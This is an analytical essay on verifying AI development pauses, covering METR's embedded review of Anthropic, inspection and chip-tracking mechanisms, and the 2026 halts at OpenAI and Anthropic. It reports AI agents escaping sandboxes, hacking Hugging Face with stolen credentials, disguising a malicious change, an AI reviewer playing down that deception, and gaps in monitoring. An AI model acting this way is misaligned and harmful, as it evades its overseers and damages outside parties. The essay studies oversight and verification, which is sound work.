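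METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration, based on Anthropic's capability index, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions, such as a different spread of difficulty among the test tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are understated or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

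METR then looked for the cause of the speed-up. It was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR's figure of about 80% is a subjective estimate. METR also heard that AI mostly assists people and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

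Most of the team concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, though they would not have been surprised if it had risen by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is too wide to show whether a pause meant to start when the pace doubled should have begun.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its work considerably, but by less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. From the private data METR calculated 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the company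 was to its own threshold, and only someone with the private report could have known this.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The published version includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

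Outsiders would need these numbers to work out whether the speed-up is self-reinforcing, because public estimates of algorithmic progress vary too much to settle the question. METR has seen Anthropic's figures. Other outsiders have to rely on METR's finding that no significant bottleneck was in sight for the next 12 months. METR was not confident in that finding.

METR was also going to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between capability research and safety, but Anthropic removed this from the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Any pause that exempts safety work would depend on that division.

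The rules for this assessment let Anthropic redact more than those announced on 15 October, even though METR published three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the work "began well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators.

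| Arrangement | Can the developer block publication? | What can it remove? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI | Yes | Anything, because OpenAI approves the text |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Yes | Anything, because Anthropic approves the text |
| METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic | Not the main conclusions | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic's middle tier | No | Some information, and the evaluator can object publicly |
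| Anthropic's highest tier | No | Narrow categories, and the evaluator can object publicly |

The October terms might have saved some of the evidence. A forecast, or an estimate of yearly algorithmic progress, is neither customer data nor legal advice, and it need not reveal a model's architecture. But the news reports give these categories as examples, so there may be others. The terms will be tested when the embedded team wants to publish a number that Anthropic considers commercially valuable. METR's own conditions would not have protected the evidence, because METR asked only for transparency about redactions, and it lost most of its best material even though it got that transparency.

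### Choosing and paying the assessor

Anthropic chooses who assesses it and can decide not to invite them back. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Money is less of a problem. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR lives on donations, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. But assessors and developers recruit from the same small group of experts. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

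The best evidence of METR's independence is its record of disagreeing with Anthropic. In May, METR published its finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Because Anthropic planned corrections, METR also wrote an updated review, but it published both versions and recommends that readers use the original. Otherwise the public might have seen only a corrected report and a milder review. An assessor afraid of losing its access would probably have been less openly critical. However, Anthropic remains free to choose a more timid assessor next time.

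Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. In the United States, these examiners work for public agencies and have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank cannot dismiss them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, funds itself with fees it charges them, so an assessor can take an industry's money without being chosen by the company it examines. Senior examiners must also wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised.

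Developers could copy much of this by letting a common body, like the shared auditor Alaga and Schuett recommended, assign the evaluators. A smaller step Anthropic could take now is an outside review of its risk report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its public mission, may request one, but thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not do so for the August report.

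### Six people in a large company

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Krell thinks the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He also expects a team of six with employee-level access to spend most of its time just keeping up with the volume of documents.

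A small team can still do well on a narrow question. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But finding some weaknesses is much easier than establishing that there are no more. Krell has seen auditors of large computer systems report real problems in the areas they had time to examine, while their clients assumed the other areas were sound.

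Suppose that evaluators can read a random 2% of a developer's records and would recognise any violation they saw. If a violation left traces in 200 records, they would have a 98% chance of reading at least one of them. With 50 traces the chance would be 64%, and with five it would be about 10%. The evaluators would therefore probably notice a big undeclared project, so they could help confirm a halt, but they could easily miss two engineers who used a forbidden model for a week. These figures assume that the evaluators pick the records. If the developer picks them, the chance of finding a violation could be close to zero.

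The acceleration study took about 27 weeks of one person's work. A team of six has about 11 times that much working time in a year, but it also has to cover incidents, safeguards and every other risk. AI could read far more records than people can, and METR used most of its free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis. But an evaluator who uses Claude to audit Anthropic relies on the company's own model. Anthropic's automation index has the same problem, because the company's models rate the work. METR has also warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so a developer would have to protect its logs from the agents they record.

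Krell's suggestion is to see whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. He would still rather have six than none.

### Commercial secrecy

McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, particularly during a pause, when publishing the most productive research methods would help any developer that had not stopped. It applies much less to a total figure for how much algorithms improved in a year, from which rivals could learn how well Anthropic is doing but not how to do the same. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had other reasons to be careful about such figures.

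Developers also have reason to worry about leaks from the assessor. In two security incidents at METR earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an organisation holding several developers' training records would be an attractive target.

Bank examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, so the public relies on an agency that has read everything and has the legal power to act on it. No regulator has to receive METR's full report, and METR can criticise Anthropic but cannot order it to do anything. thezvi wants Congress to obtain the report, by subpoena if necessary. An easier improvement would be for a second organisation to read the same evidence and publish whether it agrees. METR's own team was not unanimous, so a second organisation might reach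 a different conclusion.

### Rivals and foreign governments

American developers have already accepted a common assessor for some purposes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could examine the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR was able to state that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redactions were important to its conclusions. The companies may have found this easier because studying this risk reveals less about how to train a better model.

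Letting METR in is also different from relying on its findings about a competitor. If OpenAI had to decide whether to stop based on METR's report about Anthropic, it would see the same redacted version as everyone else and have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself describes as open to several interpretations. OpenAI could ask for an evaluator of its choosing to join the team at Anthropic. The evaluator would be allowed to report back only the answers to questions both companies had agreed on beforehand, such as whether the acceleration had passed a stated level. Anthropic could ask for the same at OpenAI.

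A foreign government would object more strongly. METR is based in California, belongs to an American government consortium on AI safety and works with British and European agencies. These connections might reassure Britain or the EU, but China could hardly regard METR as neutral. China would presumably want its own inspectors, and no American developer would willingly give them an employee's access to its training methods. The inspectors would probably have to settle for narrower access, perhaps examining agreed records on the developer's premises and taking away only their conclusions. This might be enough to confirm a few simple facts, but not to make a judgement as difficult as METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research.

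## Checking that one developer has stopped

Confirming that a developer has stopped a particular kind of work is easier in principle than estimating how much AI speeds up its research, because nobody has to guess what would have happened without AI. The checker looks for jobs, experiments or uses of a model that should have stopped. However, the developer keeps nearly all the records, so it is hard to know whether they are complete.

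*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check a ban on such research. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed the list for an international agreement, but many of the mechanisms would also work for a pause at one company. A sensible check would start with the developer's own inventory, then test it against evidence that is harder to fake.

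### From an inventory to surprise visits

The developer first declares every data centre it owns or rents, the chips in each one, and every job running on them, with its start date, purpose and the model involved. It also lists every copy of the paused model's weights. The declaration proves little by itself, but it makes later findings easier to interpret, because an undeclared job is itself a violation. Rivals could learn a lot from the list, including roughly how big the developer's next model will be and when it will be ready. The developer could therefore show the list only to the assessor and publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that reveals nothing about the list but would no longer match if the list were changed. The developer could still leave things out of the declaration, such as chips it rents through another company.

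Next, the checker compares the job records with how busy the chips were. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the declared jobs, idle time and breakdowns should add up to that total. The checker also compares the records with the total on the electricity supplier's meter, which the developer does not control. These comparisons would expose a large undeclared training run while revealing little else except how busy the company is.

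Power totals are too coarse to reveal a small undeclared job. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, a cluster of 100,000 chips uses about 140 megawatts. A meter accurate to 0.5% could be off by 700 kilowatts, enough to run 500 chips. The totals will also add up if a job's declared size is correct but its label is wrong, so the checker has to open a random sample of jobs and see what they do.

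The third check is whether anyone is using the paused model in capability research. This is easiest to check if nobody can use the model at all. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible. A checker would then expect no log entries for that model. But outside investigators could not question the model either, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*.

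If the model stays in use for customers or safety work, the checker needs logs of who used it and why. These logs contain customers' data and researchers' unpublished ideas, and they may have gaps. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that only 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring last summer. The company has since extended monitoring to all internal deployments where models use tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But a researcher can ask a model for ideas in an ordinary chat without tools. Logging also can't undo what the model contributed before the halt.

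Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but that doesn't show whether its developer has stopped. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, but a developer can still use an unreleased model internally to work on its successor.

Reviewing code and experiment plans is a more direct check on the research itself. In Scher's version, an AI system screens all of a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, and reports to inspectors only what matters for compliance, such as that a file contains a new training algorithm. Without a filter like this, the review would expose more secrets than any other check, because the code would be valuable to competitors. Developers could also register experiments in advance, which would prevent accidental violations and make an unregistered experiment hard to excuse. However, inspectors would have to make sure the review covered all the code,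 and researchers often can't predict what an experiment will lead to.

People may know about work that left no record, so the checker should interview the engineers who run the clusters as well as the researchers. Interviews can reveal trade secrets, so a company may want to rule some topics out, but the checker would then learn nothing about them. Whistleblowers can come forward without being asked. As a model, Scher points to an American programme that pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the money the regulator collects, protects them from retaliation and lets them stay anonymous. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

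Suppose each person who knows about a hidden project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87% if 200 people know, but only about 10% if ten people know. As AI agents take over more of the work, a hidden project will need fewer people, so whistleblowing will become a weaker check.

Finally, the checker repeats these steps without notice. If inspectors visit on 12 random days a year, the chance that at least one visit falls during a month-long violation is about 64%. For a four-day violation, it is only about 12%. If the developer must keep tamper-proof logs for 30 days, a visit up to 30 days after the four-day violation can also detect it, which raises the chance of detection to about 69%. These figures assume that the inspectors would recognise what they saw.

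Inspectors on a surprise visit may also see secrets that have nothing to do with the pause. OpenAI limited that risk in last summer's review of its monitoring by escorting the two visiting researchers and giving them devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But an escort gives the company some control over where inspectors go. Visits should also be routine. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state cannot refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have had full-time resident inspectors since 1978.

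### How Scher ranks the 28 mechanisms

Scher groups the mechanisms by what they target and ranks those within each group by priority. The ranking is an informal judgement that balances how well a mechanism would work against likely violators with its drawbacks, such as lost privacy and the research needed to build it.

| Target | Mechanisms, highest priority first |
|---|---|
| Secret projects | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown targets; interviews; international search warrants; public emphasis on compliance by leaders; lie detection; sting operations |
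| Known developers | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; monitoring of chip design tools; monitoring of chip factories; signed statements from several employees; advance registration of research plans; review before publication; education of researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained capability gains; controlled workplaces |
| Declared chips | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of what users ask models and what the models produce; review of training data; monitoring of chips for banned experiments; limiting chips to approved models |
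| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; securing algorithms and data |

Five of the 28, including leaders' statements and education, make violations less likely but do not verify anything in the usual sense. Others would produce weak evidence. Signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions would cost little to collect, but Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent violator. In a sting operation, investigators might pretend to recruit for a secret project, or to want chips for one, and see who accepts. Police use the method against drug dealers and terrorists. It would catch individuals who were willing to break the rules, but it would miss a company that did its banned research with existing staff and chips.

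Reviewing large training runs for new methods is one of the most useful ways to check a pause at a known developer. A developer can hide small experiments, but it gains most from the results by using them in a big run, which is much harder to hide. When the pause begins, the developer could deposit a sealed record of its methods, which an assessor would compare with the first big run afterwards. A new method with no declared origin would suggest that research had continued. This evidence would come too late to stop the research, and some staff would no doubt claim they had thought of the idea before the pause.

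Whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements need little preparation. Checks on what chips are doing still need a lot of research, and Scher's other open problems are also serious:

- Secret data centres are the biggest problem. Once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, a secret project would need only chips and a copy of a capable model.
- An AI system that reviews code must be good at the job and hard to fool, and must not sabotage the review.
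- Inspectors can't yet reliably confirm which data a developer used to train a model.
- Tests cannot establish the most that a model is capable of, and researchers can't accurately predict how much better a model should get from a given amount of compute and data. An unexplained gain is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof.
- Governments could misuse the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

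Scher also leaves open which research the agreement would ban. An inspector needs that definition before almost any other tool on the list, because a code reviewer can't flag a banned algorithm without knowing which algorithms are banned.

### Why research is harder to check than training

A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but the research behind it can require very few. Scher cites Barnett's study of the methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large language models. About half of the methods needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s, a common AI chip, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. At 40% of their top speed, eight H100s would do that much computation in just under four days. The 500 chips that could go undetected within an electricity meter's margin of error could therefore run more than 5,000 such experiments a year.

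The same experiment can also be both safety work and capability research. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI had a new model compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. The model came up with a new schedule for reducing the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training. OpenAI describes this as an example of how the model's persistence can lead it to exploit weaknesses in its environment. A pause that exempted safety evaluations would have allowed the test, and the company would have gained a new training method from it.

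AI agents add a further problem because they can do research on chips that appear to be serving customers. An agent that works out a training method and writes the code for it does the same kind of computing as one that answers a customer's question. The checker would have to examine the model's output, and Scher suggests using automated classifiers. Developers already run classifiers to detect other prohibited uses, and extending them to AI research would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to an outsider that the classifiers cover everything, or to stop somebody from disguising the research as permitted work.

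There are also reasons for optimism. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer eventually needs bigger tests to advance the frontier. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative. If effort fell to 10%, the growth equation implies that software would at first improve at 10% of its former pace if λ is 1, or 32% if λ is one half.

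This estimate assumes that people are still doing the research. AI agents are easy to copy, and a handful of people could direct many of them. But monitoring agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, so a checker might be allowed to read everything an agent writes, which no developer could reasonably demand of its staff.

### Whether to rely on records that AI systems keep

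AI agents write a growing share of the records a checker would read, including experiment summaries and descriptions of code changes. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private repository and gave it an innocuous description. METR had another AI agent review the transcript, but that reviewer's summary did not make clear that the agent's action was malicious and deceptive. In a follow-up review, a second reviewer, also an AI agent, said the first reviewer might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change on their message board. METR did not see either reviewer lie outright and had no specific evidence that either had deliberately played down the deception.

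The same mistake could undermine a pause if one agent labels a capability experiment a safety test, another approves it, and a third accepts the label. METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol for its analysis, although Sol had played a minor part in the incident. METR had only a short time to investigate, and people could not have read all the transcripts in that time. It used about $400,000 worth of AI output, at public prices, to examine roughly a week of activity.

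More monitoring would leave fewer gaps. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a newer system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more compute. The system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. But it looks for unauthorised access, data theft and sabotage, not for research that a pause forbids, and it still relies on AI to judge other AI.

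Records that AI systems keep are useful for finding violations, but a clean record is weak evidence that none occurred. A checker should put more trust in logs that the systems cannot edit, such as those from the job scheduler and the network, and should receive copies immediately. Even these logs need protection, since *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring.

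A model from another developer could do the first reading, while people read a random sample. The checker could also plant fake violations to measure how many the model misses. If the checker plants 100 and the model finds them all, the checker can be 95% confident that the model misses no more than about 3% of similar violations, though real ones may be harder to spot.

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped some of their work this year. In each case, the main public evidence is the company's own account.

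| Halt | What the developer said it would stop | What continued | Who confirmed it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | OpenAI | OpenAI ended it after two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | OpenAI | OpenAI ended the hold on 28 August |
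| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Security testing by AI agents | OpenAI | OpenAI resumed on 1 October after its own tests and repairs |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and external hacking evaluations | The halt did not cover lower-risk environments | Anthropic | The pause on environments lasted several weeks |
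| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | Anthropic, whose share prospectus also mentions a delay | Anthropic plans to start in January but may wait longer |

In early July, agents in OpenAI's hacking evaluations found ways to reach the internet and shared them on an improvised message board. By 4 July, their activity had knocked out an internal server. According to OpenAI's timeline, the security team blocked one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, and the evaluations then resumed. About a week later, agents broke into Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

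OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the incident that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The team had repaired the faults it knew about, but this did not show that the agents were contained. Rebuilding the server was a routine repair, but it also removed evidence by clearing the message board. A pause agreement should require developers to copy the logs before they fix anything.

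On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It had also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks that involved executing code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed these tasks one by one. The announcement did not include the dates of the two-week pause. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing *The Guardian*, reports that the company would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace.

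Even an outsider with perfect power records would need the dates of the pause to know which fortnight to examine. An assessor who had them could compare each model's weights at the start and end. But "intended for deployment" describes a plan, so the assessor would also have to check that OpenAI had not reclassified a run as pure research.

Checking the hold on the largest run would require different evidence. A run that has not started has no job to inspect, so the assessor would look for chips set aside for it and check that no similar run had taken its place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives 28 August as the end of the hold. The company had said it would first use smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence that the model was aligned. The assessor would need to know what result would have kept the hold in place.

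The September pause began after a research model exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company's statement that it paused frontier training on 20 September, after the model found a way out of an "offline world", a stored copy of the web in which OpenAI now trains its agents. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside chatbot.

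OpenAI then used teams of agents, run by its models with the strongest hacking abilities, to look for more weaknesses. The agents found some in almost every service that still had an outside connection. In chip logs, this work would have looked much like the tool use that OpenAI had just paused. An agreement would need to list exemptions for such work beforehand and limit the compute it may use.

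OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had repaired the weaknesses and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit may remain, and the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests.

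OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If a rival had stopped when OpenAI did and waited for this announcement to resume, it would have stayed idle for 22 extra days. A joint pause would need a rule that developers give notice before they resume. Business Standard reports that OpenAI complained the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, which is one reason it wants common industry standards.

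In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external hacking evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks and the software in which a model attempts them. Power readings would not help verify that these environments were paused, because chips do the same kind of work in a risky environment as in a safe one. A checker would need the full list of environments, Anthropic's rule for classifying them as higher-risk, and job records showing which ones each training run used.

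The pretraining delay is easier to check while it lasts, because a frontier pretraining run is large. METR's embedded evaluators could confirm from Anthropic's job records that no such run had started. To confirm that Anthropic had postponed anything, they would also need planning documents from before the decision, such as chip reservations for November. According to Lotz, Amodei says that the company wants the time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay.

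Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continues during the delay. If pretraining efficiency triples every year, it rises about 14% in six weeks, so the January run would get more out of the same chips. The evaluators should also find out how Anthropic used the chips reserved for the run during the delay. If it used them for experiments, the delay may have sped up its research on new methods.

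## Accounting for chips and large training runs across countries

The checks on a single developer assume that it lets inspectors in. A pause between countries also has to cover undeclared data centres, so the other parties have to locate a country's chips before they can check what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, gives states three tasks: confirm that declared work is what its owner claims, account for all other time on the chips in known data centres, and establish that nobody has hidden a large number of chips elsewhere.

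A cheating government would cheat where these checks are weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in known data centres, but a search would find only 40% of hidden data centres, the government would build a hidden one and have a 40% chance of getting caught.

### Why the checks start with chips

Training a frontier model takes data, methods and chips. Data and methods can fit on a few drives, but 100,000 chips fill a large building and use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues centre their proposals on chips because physical objects are easier to control and because they expect AI to depend on chips however its methods change.

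Few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Building a secret factory that could make chips good enough for frontier AI is not currently feasible.

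An example shows how many chips a violation would take. Suppose a training run needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's top speed. On 100,000 chips the run takes

5 × 10^26 / (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 145 days. At 1.4 to 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, the cluster draws 140 to 150 megawatts. On 10,000 hidden chips the same run would take about four years, and a government that wanted to finish within a year would have to hide about 40,000.

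How much a hidden cluster matters depends on what the agreement bans. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which limit the compute for a single training run. The limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to complete the run in the example and two smaller ones.

| Hidden chips | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
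|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 40 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 100 | 400 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A strict limit therefore requires a much more thorough search. Newer chips are faster than the H100, so fewer of them would do the same work.

### Registries and supply-chain records

A chip registry works much like a vehicle registry. The factory records each chip's serial number, the buyer reports where the chip is, and the entry is updated whenever the chip is sold or moved. New chips are comparatively easy to include because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). A registry is also among the least intrusive methods because it reveals only how many chips an owner has and where they are. A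 military might still object to disclosing that.

The main weakness is the stock of chips that already exists. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, but only about 3 million to a particular facility. Of the 4.5 million it could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. If one government held them all, and they were as fast as the chips in the example, it could finish the run in about two weeks. They are more likely spread among many owners, so this is the worst case.

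Smuggling makes the records less complete. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* quotes Senator Mike Rounds' office as saying that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. At $30,000 a chip, eight transactions of that size would buy about 27,000 chips, enough to complete the run in a year and a half. The bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay people who report illegal exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. It still needs the House's approval.

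A registry also needs a definition of an AI chip. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Leaving them out creates a loophole, but including them would mean tracking hardware in people's homes.

### Satellite images and power records

Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is visible from above. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what satellite images would show for clusters of different sizes. They assume about 1 kilowatt per chip, somewhat less than in the example, so 10,000 H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat. Removing it takes rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger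 ones.

A facility with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. One with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive equipment outside. In a test, an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, much as this analysis would predict. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single study using public images, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

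Electricity records provide some independent evidence of where data centres are, because a data centre draws almost the same power day and night while most businesses do not. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. A foreign checker would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a site with its own generators might not appear in the company's records.

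A country can already use satellites to look for another country's data centres without its permission, but the images cannot show whether a data centre is doing AI work, let alone whether that work is banned. Satellites are also much less reliable when a government is trying to hide its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A government could also split 10,000 chips among ten sites that each look like a supermarket from above, and train one model across them. For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory and use the search for secret data centres as a supplement.

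### Inspections

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre and compare the serial numbers on its chips with the registry. They can ask to see a random sample of the registered chips instead of checking every one. If 1,000 of the 100,000 registered chips are missing, a random sample of 300 from the registry has a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A more demanding version, with destructive tests on sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies visits as established but invasive. It also lists video inspection, which is intrusive mainly during setup.

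Between inspections, the operator could take chips away and use them elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras pointed at the chips and jointly monitored gates, which have a precedent in nuclear arms treaties. They also propose moving AI chips into a few data centres, where fewer inspectors could watch more of them. Companies could still own the chips and use them remotely.

Counting chips does not show what they are computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to switch off chips if inspectors cannot adequately verify what they are doing, with continued checks that they stay off. This is probably the most reliable way to verify a halt with existing technology. It would also cut off every customer who depended on those chips, so states would probably reserve it for emergencies.

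### Features built into chips or placed beside them

Some chips could provide evidence of their location. A server at a known site sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose round trip takes 10 milliseconds is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. A 10-millisecond round trip from a server in Singapore would rule out China, but could not show whether the chip was in Malaysia or Indonesia.

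The owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but cannot make it seem closer without the chip's secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main weakness. Some existing chips, including H100s, contain a suitable key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is safe from the most capable governments. The method is unobtrusive because it reveals only a rough location.

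A US law may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department ensure that exported AI chips have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* traces the bill to a congressional report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this in writing, and that Nvidia did not respond to a request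 for comment.

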